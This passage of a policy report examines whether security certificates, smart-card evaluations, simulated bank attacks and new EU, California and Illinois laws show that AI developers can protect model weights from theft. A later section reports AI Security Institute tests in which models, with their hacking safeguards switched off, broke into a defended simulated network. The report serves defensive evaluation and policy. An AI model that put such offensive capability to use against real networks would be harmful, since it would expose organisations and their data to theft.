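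Checking the auditor's name and licence would catch an invented firm but not a real one that signs whatever it receives. To detect the second kind, a customer with the full report has to look for details specific to the audited company, such as the names of its systems, the number of items the auditor sampled and at least a few minor exceptions. The customer can also ask the auditor whether it issued the report. None of these checks is conclusive, since an auditor willing to sign false conclusions might also confirm them.

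METR published its whole SOC 2 report, so anyone can see the auditor's name, the system examined and the controls. A frontier developer would have good reason to remove details that could help a thief, but it could still publish the rest. Outsiders could then compare its report with others from the same auditor. People compared the reports of Delve's customers in this way only after a leak.

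## Do certified organisations suffer fewer breaches?

Microsoft and LiteLLM both suffered breaches after obtaining certificates, but two cases can't show whether certified organisations are breached less often than others. The best-known evidence of fewer breaches comes from Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme much simpler than SOC 2 or ISO 27001. The government reports that organisations certified under the scheme make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance.

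### Five controls against common attacks

Cyber Essentials grew out of investigations by CESG, a British government security agency, into attacks on several large organisations. Anne W, an official at CESG's successor, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writes in *A decade of Cyber Essentials* that CESG judged that the attackers were capable but used ordinary techniques, and that one or more of just five controls would have stopped the attacks from progressing.

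The scheme launched in 2014 with those five controls: firewalls, secure configuration of devices, limits on what each user can access, malware protection, and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation completes a self-assessment questionnaire, a board member signs it and an outside body reviews it. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. Both certificates last a year. In the year to February 2024, 31,294 organisations held the basic certificate and 9,905 of them also held Plus, according to the government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (Pye Tait Consulting, 2024).

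Unlike SOC 2 and ISO 27001, Cyber Essentials sets the same controls for every organisation and specifies the kind of attack they should stop. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* describes this as an attack from the internet using publicly known tools. Pye Tait Consulting cautions that the scheme does not address more advanced, targeted attacks. The UK government's public overview, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, describes the protection less precisely, as covering "almost all cyber threats".

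### Where the 92% comes from

The 92% figure comes from the company that provides the free insurance bundled with certification. Anne W cited it in November 2024 without giving the number of policies or claims, the year, or any adjustment for differences between the two groups. An earlier figure of 80% came from comparing 2022 claims by certified organisations with those by others that had the same insurance policy but no certificate.

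The bundled insurance is only for organisations with an annual turnover under £20 million, and it pays out at most £25,000. No leading AI developer would qualify, and the figure mostly describes small firms. Claims are also an imperfect count of breaches, because a firm that got its policy free may forget to use it, and a firm that paid for the same policy may have bought it because it expected to need it. The number of claims could also be so small that a few more or fewer would change the percentage noticeably. If an insurer expected 25 claims from certified firms, it would report 80% fewer after receiving five and 92% fewer after receiving two.

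A bigger problem is selection, because careful firms are more likely to seek a certificate. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* points out that fewer than 1% of eligible organisations were certified in early 2024, so certified firms were an unusual group. When Pye Tait Consulting asked users how far they would have adopted each control without the scheme, the average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. If they are right, much of the difference in claims reflects the kind of firm that applies. They may be overstating this, though, and 35% said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it, which has little to do with being careful.

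If certified firms make 92% fewer claims, uncertified firms claim 12.5 times as often. Suppose every firm is either careful or careless and certification has no effect, so selection explains the whole gap. Careless firms would then have to be at least 12.5 times as common among uncertified firms as among certified ones, and at least 12.5 times as likely to claim as careful firms. Selection that strong seems unlikely, so if the 92% figure is sound, the controls probably explain some of the difference. For the earlier figure of 80%, both ratios need only be 5, which is more plausible.

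Requiring a whole network of firms to get certified provides a better test than comparing volunteers with everyone else, because the firms don't choose whether to certify. St James's Place, a wealth manager, requires Cyber Essentials Plus across its network of partner firms and reports around 80% fewer security incidents, according to IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024*. IASME runs the scheme, so it has an interest in the result. St James's Place may also have improved its partners' security in other ways at the same time, and the summary includes no comparison with a similar network that did not require the certificate.

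Pye Tait Consulting, which carried out the government's evaluation, decided against measuring the scheme's effect on successful attacks, because attacks may be infrequent and organisations may not disclose them. It instead surveyed 606 current and former users and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. Of the users, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats. But the organisations without certificates were about as confident in their own security, which Pye Tait attributed to overconfidence. Among users asked whether incidents had fallen since they began using the scheme to manage risks from suppliers, 8% said yes, 35% said no and 57% couldn't tell.

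### A test on paper

*Basic Cyber Hygiene*, a government-sponsored study by university researchers Such, Ciholas and colleagues, examined which known software flaws the five controls would block. The researchers drew 200 flaws at random from the 10,488 that a public database had recorded over two years. They then studied four small and medium-sized firms, in finance, specialist scientific services, web development and hospitality, by interviewing staff and reviewing how the firms had set up their systems. Of the 200 flaws, 137 applied to at least one firm. Two researchers independently judged whether the controls would deal with each one.

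| Judgement | Flaws | Share of the 137 |
|---|---|---|
| The controls would block it | 95 | 69.3% |
| The controls would partly block it | 40 | 29.2% |
| The controls would not block it | 2 | 1.5% |

Pye Tait Consulting also cites a figure of 99% from *Cyber security controls effectiveness* (Such, Vidler and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report on this research. That figure seems to count partly blocked flaws as blocked.

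In 38 of the 40 partial cases, the firm would be safe only once the software's maker had released a fix. Until then, installing updates promptly doesn't help. This matters for model weights because states are the attackers most likely to know of flaws that the maker has not yet discovered.

Nobody attacked the four firms in the study by Such and colleagues. The researchers assumed that the firms would follow the scheme almost perfectly, and they left out insiders, phishing and targeted attacks. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), a review of research on which security measures work, adds that attackers exploit only about 5% of known flaws, choosing those that give the best return for their effort rather than picking at random. The four-firm study is good evidence that the controls suit the threat they were designed for, but it can't show how many attacks a certified firm would avoid.

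### ISO 27001, SOC 2 and breaches

There seems to be no good study of whether SOC 2 or ISO 27001, the two certificates that AI developers cite, reduces breaches.

Pandey's thesis on 40 major data breaches from 2014–2015 and 2019–2024 compares organisations with and without ISO 27001. It identifies access control, operations security and supplier relations as the areas most relevant to prevention. But a sample of breaches cannot show how often certified organisations are breached. Finding 10 certified organisations among the 40 would be a good result for ISO 27001 if half of all similar organisations were certified, but a bad one if only a tenth were.

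Investors seem to value the certificate. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* covers 111 announcements of ISO 27001 certification and finds that share prices rose more than expected. Investors may have expected fewer breaches, but they could equally have expected more customers.

The available research on SOC audits is about which companies buy them. Schoenfeld's *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits* reports that about 29% of S&P 500 companies have one, and that companies that manage data for corporate customers are more likely to. Holding other companies' data makes a company an attractive target, so a simple comparison might find more breaches among audited companies even if the audits helped prevent them.

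Such comparisons are hard to interpret, and South Korea is an example. The law firm Shin & Kim says the country's national certificate, ISMS-P, follows ISO 27001. In October 2025 a lawmaker published figures on breaches in the first half of that year.

 

The Asia Business Daily's *ISMS Reduced to "Formal Certification"... Hacking Surges After Yoon Administration's Simplification Policy* reports that breaches reported by South Korean private companies had risen by more than 50% overall, and by more than 75% at companies with the basic ISMS certificate. These increases in the number of breaches don't show whether a certified company was more likely to suffer one. The government also requires some companies to hold the certificate, and large ones with a lot of personal data would attract attackers anyway. Still, some certified companies suffered major breaches, including the telecoms operators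 SK Telecom and KT. The Asia Business Daily's *Comprehensive Overhaul of Information Security Certification Program* reports that in April 2026 the government announced a move from checking documents towards continuous on-site inspection.

Breaches can also lead organisations to improve their security, which makes comparisons harder to interpret. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) interviews the same organisations repeatedly. Those that had suffered a harmful incident were more likely to have improved their adherence to all five Cyber Essentials controls by the next interview, while those with only minor incidents showed no clear change. A one-off survey could therefore find good controls and past breaches in the same firms, which would make the controls look ineffective even if they work. Firms with better monitoring may also report more incidents because they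 notice more of them.

Research on individual controls is more encouraging. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* brings together 18 studies of organisations facing real attackers, 11 from industry and seven from universities. The two most effective measures were reducing the number of ways into a network and installing security updates quickly. In one insurance study, firms that had hardened their systems, for example by switching off services they didn't need, were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim. In another, firms that ran software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times more likely to make one. Cyber Essentials, SOC 2 and ISO 27001 all deal with this kind of routine work.

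The review also includes weaker results. Requiring a second proof of identity at login protected individual accounts very well, but it had the smallest effect of 11 controls in the insurance study, which compared whole organisations, perhaps because firms applied it unevenly. In a study of web-hosting companies, size explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks, and dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. Most of the studies found correlations, so selection affects them too. The review concludes that how an organisation runs a control seems to matter more than whether it has one. This weakens certificates as evidence, since a reader usually learns only that the organisation passed.

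An ISO 27001 certificate does not guarantee that an organisation has basic security controls. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 53 organisations that held ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, but the result makes sense because ISO 27001 lets each organisation choose its own controls.

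### Why these numbers say little about a state

Nearly all the attacks behind these figures are opportunistic, so the figures provide almost no evidence about whether certification stops determined adversaries. Suppose uncertified firms make 1,000 insurance claims, of which 995 follow opportunistic attacks and five follow attacks that targeted a specific firm. If certification prevented 920 of the 995 and none of the five, the insurer would report 92% fewer claims. If it also prevented all five, the reduction would be 92.5%.

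An opportunistic criminal who finds one firm's server up to date can also move on to another firm, which would appear in the claims data as a success for the first firm's certificate. A spy who wants a particular model's weights can't get them from a different firm, so would look for another way into the same developer.

Researchers who separated targeted attacks from other attacks found that protection was weaker against the targeted ones. A study of Google accounts, cited in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, found that login checks on a user's own device stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing but 76% of targeted attacks, so the targeted attacks succeeded four times as often.

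Insurance data would also leave out the theft that AI developers fear most, which is the secret copying of their model weights, because a developer can't claim for a theft it hasn't noticed. Ransomware does lead to claims, since victims know they have been attacked and have losses to recover.

### What the basics add for model weights

The history of Cyber Essentials is a reason to expect basic controls to matter against strong attackers. The attackers that CESG investigated were capable but used ordinary techniques, presumably because those were enough. A state has little reason to use a secret software flaw against a developer that has left a known one open, because each use risks revealing the secret flaw, and the software's maker can then fix it.

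An attacker can choose the cheapest route that works, so closing that route raises the cost of an attack to that of the next cheapest. The table compares invented costs with the budgets RAND assigns to each class of attacker.

| Routes still open | Cost of the cheapest | Attackers who can't afford it |
|---|---|---|
| An unpatched server, a bribed employee, a set of secret flaws | $5,000 | Amateurs (OC1) |
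| A bribed employee, a set of secret flaws | $200,000 | Also professionals looking for easy targets (OC2) |
| A set of secret flaws | $2 million | Also crime syndicates and industrial spies (OC3) |

Installing updates raises the attacker's cost fortyfold in this example, but a leading state agency, with up to $10 million for a standard operation, can afford the attack in every row. Cyber Essentials also doesn't address bribery, so a developer that kept improving its patching would stay in the second row, and it would fall back to the first if it forgot to update a single server.

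Basic controls also make a skilled intruder easier to notice, because they reduce the number of alerts from common attacks. Suppose a security team receives 500 alerts a week, mostly from common malware, and has time to investigate 50. If a spy sets off one alert and the team picks at random, it has a 10% chance of investigating that alert. If better updates and malware protection cut the total to 100, the chance rises to 50%. Real teams don't pick at random, but their time is limited, so having fewer alerts to sort through still helps.

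The stronger measures that protect weights depend on knowing what is on the network. One large company told Pye Tait Consulting that, because of Cyber Essentials, it had noticed 500–600 machines nearing the end of their supported life that nobody would otherwise have been watching. Without a full inventory, an AI developer with that many neglected machines could not be sure that none of them held an old checkpoint or had a connection that bypassed its limits on outgoing data.

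Logs matter as much as the inventory, because an alert for unexpected access to the weights works only if the system records who opened them. SOC 2 and ISO 27001 can cover monitoring, which the five preventive controls in Cyber Essentials leave out. In the insurance study that *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* cites, monitoring individual devices and keeping logs ranked third and fourth among the 11 controls. An auditor can check whether a developer keeps access logs for the systems that hold its weights, and for how long. If the weights were stolen, those logs might be the only way to find out which copy the thief took.

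## Schemes that test against attackers of a stated strength

SOC 2 and ISO 27001 don't require anyone to specify what kind of attacker a system should withstand, but other formal schemes start with that step. Laboratories that evaluate smart cards try to break them, then score how much effort a real attacker would need. In Britain and the EU, financial regulators have skilled testers imitate states and criminal gangs in attacks on banks' live systems. An AI developer could adapt both methods, though neither kind of result applies directly to the theft of model weights.

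### Scoring an attack on a smart card

Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as the chips in bank cards and passports. The manufacturer states what the product should protect and chooses how demanding the evaluation will be. A laboratory then looks for weaknesses and attempts attacks, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work.

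The manufacturer chooses the evaluation level, which determines how strong an attacker the product is tested against. *Scheme Note 22*, guidance from FMV, the Swedish agency that houses the country's certification body, explains that an evaluation at level AVA_VAN.2 gives assurance only against attackers of "Basic" potential. At AVA_VAN.5, the top level, the product has to resist attackers of "High" potential.

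ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the points for smart cards in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft update of the EU's scoring rules. Evaluators score each attack in two phases. The first, identification, is working out the attack and showing that it succeeds. The second, exploitation, is repeating it on another card by following the first attacker's instructions. In each phase, evaluators assign points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, equipment and number of cards the attacker needs.

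Suppose a laboratory recovers a card's secret key by firing a laser at the chip during a calculation and studying the faulty results. This attack is invented, but the points come from ENISA.

| Factor | To find the attack | Points | To repeat it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Between a week and a month | 3 | Between a day and a week | 4 |
| Expertise | An expert, who can devise new attacks | 5 | A proficient attacker, who can follow a procedure | 2 |
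| Knowledge of the card | Documents shared under a non-disclosure agreement | 2 | Nothing beyond the instructions | 0 |
| Access | 20 cards | 1 | 5 cards | 0 |
| Equipment | A laser workstation costing €100,000 | 3 | The same | 4 |
| Total | | 14 | | 10 |

The two phases add up to 24 points. A card whose easiest successful attack scores 31 or more resists attackers of High potential. A score of 25 to 30 means it resists Moderate attackers, 21 to 24 Enhanced-Basic and 16 to 20 Basic. A card with a lower score gets no rating. This card therefore resists attackers only up to Enhanced-Basic potential, even though the attack takes an expert and an expensive laser.

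After the manufacturer adds protections, finding the attack takes more than a month and 50 cards, and repeating it takes an expert up to a month. The score rises to 17 for identification and 14 for exploitation, or 31 in total, so the card just reaches High.

But if every card contained the same master key, a thief who extracted it once would not need to attack another card. ENISA gives no exploitation points in that case, so the improved card would score 17 and drop to Basic. Model weights are like the master key because a thief needs to steal them only once.

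ENISA treats time in a similar way. If a bank cancels lost cards within days, an attack that takes a week to extract one card's key is useless to a thief. But if the card holds a key that works across the whole system, a thief may find it worth spending a year on the attack. Stolen weights also stay useful for a long time because the developer cannot cancel them.

Evaluators can also score attacks that would take longer than their own tests. ENISA expects the testing of a new chip to take about three person-months, but evaluators may score an attack as taking more than four months if their measurements support the estimate. For example, they might recover part of a key and calculate how long the rest would take. They must justify each score, the manufacturer can challenge it, and the certification body decides if the two sides cannot agree.

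### Why a company is harder to score than a card

A laboratory can buy a hundred identical cards, destroy most of them in testing and apply the result to millions more. An AI developer has only one network, and it changes whenever someone installs an update, joins the staff or gets access to a new system, so an accurate score could become wrong within days.

GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure chips and devices, describes a milder version of this problem with connected devices. Smart cards are often hard to update, but makers of connected devices patch them regularly. Remote attacks also matter much more than physical ones for these devices, and evaluators have given little thought to attacks with several parts. A theft of weights would probably have several parts, such as a phishing email, a flaw in the login system and weeks of slow copying.

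The smart-card rules also assume that the attacker has the card and can work on it undisturbed. An intruder in a company's network risks setting off an alert at every step. A developer may depend on catching intruders more than on any single barrier, but the smart-card score has no factor for the chance of getting caught.

The method would suit some of the parts that protect weights, such as the SL5 draft's hardware cap on outgoing data and modules that store encryption keys, because these are small devices that should rarely change. A laboratory could buy several of each, attack them and report how strong an attacker each can resist. The developer would still have to show that nobody can bypass them, for example by persuading the key module's administrators to misuse it.

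### How regulators have banks attacked

CBEST is the Bank of England's testing programme for banks, insurers and other firms whose failure could disrupt the financial system. It reached its tenth anniversary in 2024, according to the Bank's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024).

Each assessment begins with threat intelligence, in which specialists study who might attack the firm and how, then write severe but plausible scenarios. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) reports that the scenarios most often featured capable state actors, organised criminals and malicious insiders. In these scenarios, attackers usually got in by compromising a supplier, tricking staff or using an insider's access.

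Testers then carry out the scenarios on the firm's live systems. Only a few people at the firm know about the test, so the security team has to respond as it would to a real intrusion. Afterwards, the firm plans its repairs under its regulators' supervision. The Bank of England wants firms to check that each repair has reduced the risk, not just that it was made. It also urges firms to change testers between assessments, and regulators will ask why if they don't.

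The EU's equivalent is TIBER-EU, a framework for what the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025) calls "controlled cyberattacks". The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires many institutions to undergo such tests. A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025) explains that the most significant banks must undergo one at least every three years. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the rules for each phase, from choosing the scope to fixing the weaknesses found. Banks can use TIBER-EU as guidance, but ECB (2025) notes that only DORA and its technical standards are binding.

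After the test, the authority confirms that the bank carried it out as DORA requires, whether or not the testers' attack succeeded. If an AI developer advertised a similar document, it would show that the developer had undergone a serious test, but a reader would still have to ask how far the testers got.

### What the testers find

The 13 CBEST assessments covered in the 2025 review recorded 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per firm. A tactic is one step in an attack, such as stealing a password or moving to another machine. The Bank of England does not publish the number of attempts or how often testers reached their final target, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

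Many of the weaknesses were ordinary. Testers exploited unpatched systems, weak passwords, and credentials that staff had left in spreadsheets and open file shares. Some help desks barely checked who was calling. Some firms had not properly separated their development systems from the systems that run the business, or had tuned their monitoring too poorly to detect data leaving. An AI developer with such poor monitoring could have its weights stolen without knowing.

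The problems are not new either. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) already stressed basic security "again". This doesn't necessarily mean banks ignore the results, since different firms may take part each year.

The Bank of England does not record which firms held ISO 27001 certificates or SOC 2 reports, so its findings cannot be used to compare certified firms with others. Some of the 13 firms probably held one, as certificates are common among large financial companies. The testers succeeded against passwords, patching, access rights and monitoring, all of which both audits can cover.

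In the 2025 review, firms rated themselves on how well they gather and use threat intelligence, and their scores beat the targets in every area. Testers found the same firms vulnerable to all those tactics. The ratings weren't wrong, since they covered only threat intelligence, but a reader who took them as a measure of security would have been badly misled.

### What a failed attack would prove about weights

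An AI developer that commissioned a test of this kind could put a dummy file the size of its weights where the real weights are stored, behind the same controls, and ask the testers to get it out. This would test the controls that protect the weights without putting the weights themselves at risk.

If the testers succeeded, the developer would know that it could not stop attackers as strong as them, and presumably not stronger ones either. If they failed, the developer would learn less, because equally strong attackers might still succeed some of the time. The table shows the upper limit on that chance, at 90% confidence, when every independent team fails. The calculation is the same as for an auditor's clean samples.

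| Failed attacks by comparable teams | Chance of success they cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 37% |
| 22 | 10% |

A single failed attack therefore rules out very little. Significant EU banks must be tested at least once every three years. At that rate, a developer would need more than 60 years to collect 22 results, and its network would have changed completely by then.

These limits apply only to attackers like the testers. Five people working for 12 weeks put in 300 working days. A standard operation by a leading state agency, as RAND describes it, takes more than 20,000 working days, so the test would amount to about 1.5% of the effort. The state may also know of software flaws that the testers don't. It can bribe or blackmail an employee, which a testing firm is not allowed to do.

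Testers can partly make up for this by starting with some of what a state could obtain. In Common Criteria evaluations, ENISA lets evaluators use "open samples", special cards on which they can switch off some protections, and adds as many as nine points, depending on how hard it would be for a real attacker to get one. A developer could likewise give its testers control of a server, as if they had exploited an unknown flaw, or the help of an employee, as if they had bribed one. The testers could then spend their 12 weeks on the remaining defences. RAND's demanding tests at SL3 already include an employee's credentials.

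The reason for a failure also matters. If the testers took over the weight store but a hardware cap on transfer speed let out only a sliver of the dummy file, the result is also some evidence about much stronger attackers, who would face the same limit unless they found a way around it. If the testers failed because they never found a flaw in the login system, a better team might find one soon after.

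Despite these limits, a simulated attack can reveal differences in security between organisations that hold the same certificates. Geller (2026) reports in *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* that the US cybersecurity agency CISA got very different results from two recent simulated attacks.

### AI attackers and the age of a result

Any result of this kind becomes weaker evidence as attackers improve. Common Criteria partly allows for this. Under ENISA's rules, the work of inventing a new attack technique stops adding points after a date that the certification body sets. *Scheme Note 22* (2020), a draft from the Swedish certification body CSEC, tells evaluators to repeat their search for publicly known flaws if 30 days pass before they finish the final report.

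The improved smart card scored exactly 31. If someone published a tool that let a proficient attacker find the weak spot within a week and repeat the attack just as quickly, and the other factors stayed the same, the score would fall to 21. The card itself would not have changed, but its rating would drop two grades to Enhanced-Basic.

AI is now making this happen quickly to networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network until April.

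*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute had spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and that its head said it had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A tester who had used only GPT-5.6 Sol could have truthfully reported that every attack failed, but that report would have been nearly worthless once attackers had the newer models.

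The price also undermines grades based on attackers' budgets. RAND assumes its weakest class of attacker, the amateur, can spend up to $1,000, enough for about six median runs. RAND had human hackers in mind, and the same money now buys far more skill than it did in 2024.

The test was easier than a real theft in some ways. The institute switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, used challenges on real software and hardware in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of those rated Hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any rated Elite. A state's best hackers may still be able to do things these models can't.

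Attacks outside the laboratory have followed with some delay. In early November, British officials said that software makers were finding far more flaws but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that used them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the NCSC described "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses behind them was new. So far, AI has mostly helped attackers exploit more quickly the basic lapses that a good audit can catch. A developer that takes a month to install updates may have been safe enough when criminals needed two months to exploit a new flaw, but not if they need two days, and its SOC 2 report for last year would look the same in both cases.

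Cheap AI attackers also make it practical to test much more often. At $168 a run, a developer could attack its own network every night for about $61,000 a year. Leading developers usually have their newest models before anyone outside does, so they can find some weaknesses before criminals can. But 22 failed runs by one model are much weaker evidence than 22 failures by different teams, because the model will tend to miss the same things each time. Readers of these results would need to know which model attacked, what access it started with, and whether a better model has appeared since.

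## What laws and audit proposals accept as proof

The EU, California and Illinois each have rules on how developers of the most advanced AI models protect their weights. None of the security provisions mentions SOC 2 or ISO 27001, and none requires a developer to show that a simulated theft failed. A developer that cited only its certificates would fall well short of complying in the EU but might come close in California.

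### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which mostly means the most capable models. A company can meet those duties by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. The code's security rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, whose lead drafters assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

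A company that signs the Code must define a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers its safeguards should stop. The goal has to cover "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors", and account for the current and expected capabilities of the company's models. Neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 requires this step. The Code doesn't name states, but a leading developer would struggle to argue that it doesn't expect them to attack. The developer still has a reason to leave out the strongest states, because its safeguards must meet its own goal and RAND's experts disagreed about whether any safeguards would stop those states.

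Many of the listed safeguards concern weights, which the Code calls parameters. The developer must keep a registry of every device and location that stores unreleased weights. It must encrypt them in storage and in transit, decrypt them only into temporary memory, and set up alerts for when anyone copies them to a device it does not manage. It must review who has access at least every six months, check the backgrounds of people who could reach the weights, and restrict the software that can read them, for example by limiting its output. A developer may replace a listed safeguard if it explains how the substitute achieves the same objective.

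The registry would have to include checkpoints in a training cluster, which OpenAI's published audit scopes don't mention. For other safeguards, the developer decides how strict to be, much as under the SOC 2 criteria. The Code doesn't set a maximum number of people with direct access or a figure for the output limit.

Before launching a model, the developer sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. The report must explain how the safeguards meet the Security Goal, including how far they align with international standards or other guidance. The Code's only example of such guidance is RAND's 2024 report on weights, but the Code doesn't require any of RAND's security levels. ISO 27001 is an international standard, so a developer could cite its ISO 27001 certificate as evidence of routine measures such as patching and managing access. The developer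 would still have to explain why its safeguards would stop the attackers it had named.

The Code is less demanding about outside review. It calls for independent validation of the safeguards "if internal expertise is inadequate", through regular external reviews "as appropriate". A developer that trusts its own security team could conclude that it needs no outside review. The developer must also carry out frequent red-teaming "as appropriate", but its own staff could do this. A SOC 2 audit of the systems that hold the weights might count as an external review, though it would be weak evidence that the safeguards work against the named attackers.

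### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must describe the developer's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders.

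SB 53 requires companies to describe their security practices and follow them, but it sets no minimum level of security. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that federal agencies should instead be able to set formal standards, including minimum safety measures, and hold companies to them.

A developer could comply with the clause on weights by summarising its access rules and citing its certificates. It must also describe how it incorporates national and international standards, and ISO 27001 is an obvious one to mention. If it wrote only that it held SOC 2 and ISO 27001, an official could object that it had described its audits instead of its practices. The leading developers write more than this. OpenAI's governance framework lists specific protections as well as certificates, and Anthropic's published compliance framework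 for SB 53 covers how it protects weights.

The law doesn't define "unreleased". The word could mean any weights the developer has never published, including those of a model behind a public service, or only the weights of models the developer hasn't launched yet. Both readings include a model still in training, which an audit of products could easily miss.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about whether a developer follows its framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A developer might break this rule by citing a product audit in a way that implied the auditor had examined its training cluster. But the state would first have to find out what the audit covered, and SB 53 doesn't require anyone independent to check. An earlier draft, described in a California State Assembly committee analysis, would have required annual outside audits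 starting in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but the final law left them out.

The state may not learn of a theft, because SB 53 requires developers to report unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer that discovered a foreign agency had copied its best model would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt as a result.

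*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, defends the law's general approach. Developers know most about the technology, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The report advises California to strengthen the organisations that can assess developers and to ensure that officials receive enough information about serious incidents. It also treats the level of detail in the published frameworks as one of the main early choices for California. This choice matters for weights because officials have almost nothing to verify if a framework cites SOC 2 without specifying the systems covered.

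California has since moved towards more checking. SB 813, signed in September, creates a class of state-approved verifiers that developers may choose to hire (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, a verifier's audit will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability. It would be sensible to treat security certificates the same way. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives officials until May 2027 to publish the criteria for verifiers. It also asks for advice on whether to require independent verification of the frameworks, and on placing verifiers inside developers' laboratories.

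In November, state officials recommended that California set baseline standards itself and require independent testing and verification throughout training and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). If California adopts these proposals, it will have to decide how much of the required testing and verification an existing certificate can replace.

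### Illinois's compulsory audit

Illinois goes further than California and New York by requiring annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's clause on weights word for word. It also requires a large developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with the section that contains the clause. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who can see unredacted material, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish the audit report,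 with any necessary redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The report must describe the auditor's methods and any major failures to comply, so the public should learn more from it than from a notice that a SOC 2 report exists.

A SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate can't replace this audit, which also covers things like how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities. The law lets a developer comply through equivalent federal rules if the state has designated them, but not through a private certificate. The auditor could still use the results of a SOC 2 audit as evidence, and an accounting firm with the right experts might carry out both audits.

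The bigger weakness is that the developer writes the framework the auditor checks. Suppose one developer promises to hold SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certificates and to limit access to the weights to staff who need it. Another promises that two people will approve every access and that the data leaving the system in a year will total no more than 1% of the weights' size. Both could receive clean audits, even though the first could prove half of its promise by showing the certificates and the second would have to show that its limit had held all year.

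The second developer also takes a greater legal risk by being precise, because a vague framework is harder to violate. A developer that fails to comply with its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A first fine would be less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer the audit rule covers, so the developer may worry more about embarrassment than the money.

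The auditor must have experience employing or hiring experts in the safety of frontier models, but the law doesn't specifically require expertise in computer security. An audit team that is well qualified to judge whether a model might help design a weapon could therefore lack the expertise to judge whether a state could steal the model's weights.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | Illinois's act |
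|---|---|---|---|
| Duty concerning weights | Define the attackers and adopt safeguards that should stop them | Describe security practices and follow them | Describe security practices and follow them |
| Independent check | External reviews if the developer's own expertise is inadequate | None required | Annual audit, from 2028 |
| Who sees the evidence | The AI Office, with redactions only for national security | The public sees a framework, with redactions | The public and state officials see the audit report, with redactions |
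| What SOC 2 or ISO 27001 can do | Support part of the developer's argument | Make up much of the description | Give the auditor some of the evidence |

### Why industry-led certification rates poorly

A government could also create a security regime specifically for AI developers. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, RAND, 2025) studied seven American security regimes, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that such regimes depend on a capable body in charge, clear security requirements, checks on compliance, and penalties or rewards. When one of these is weak, gaps in security become more common. Of these, California lacks compulsory independent checks, and both states lack common security requirements.

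Mitch and colleagues then compared four possible models for AI.

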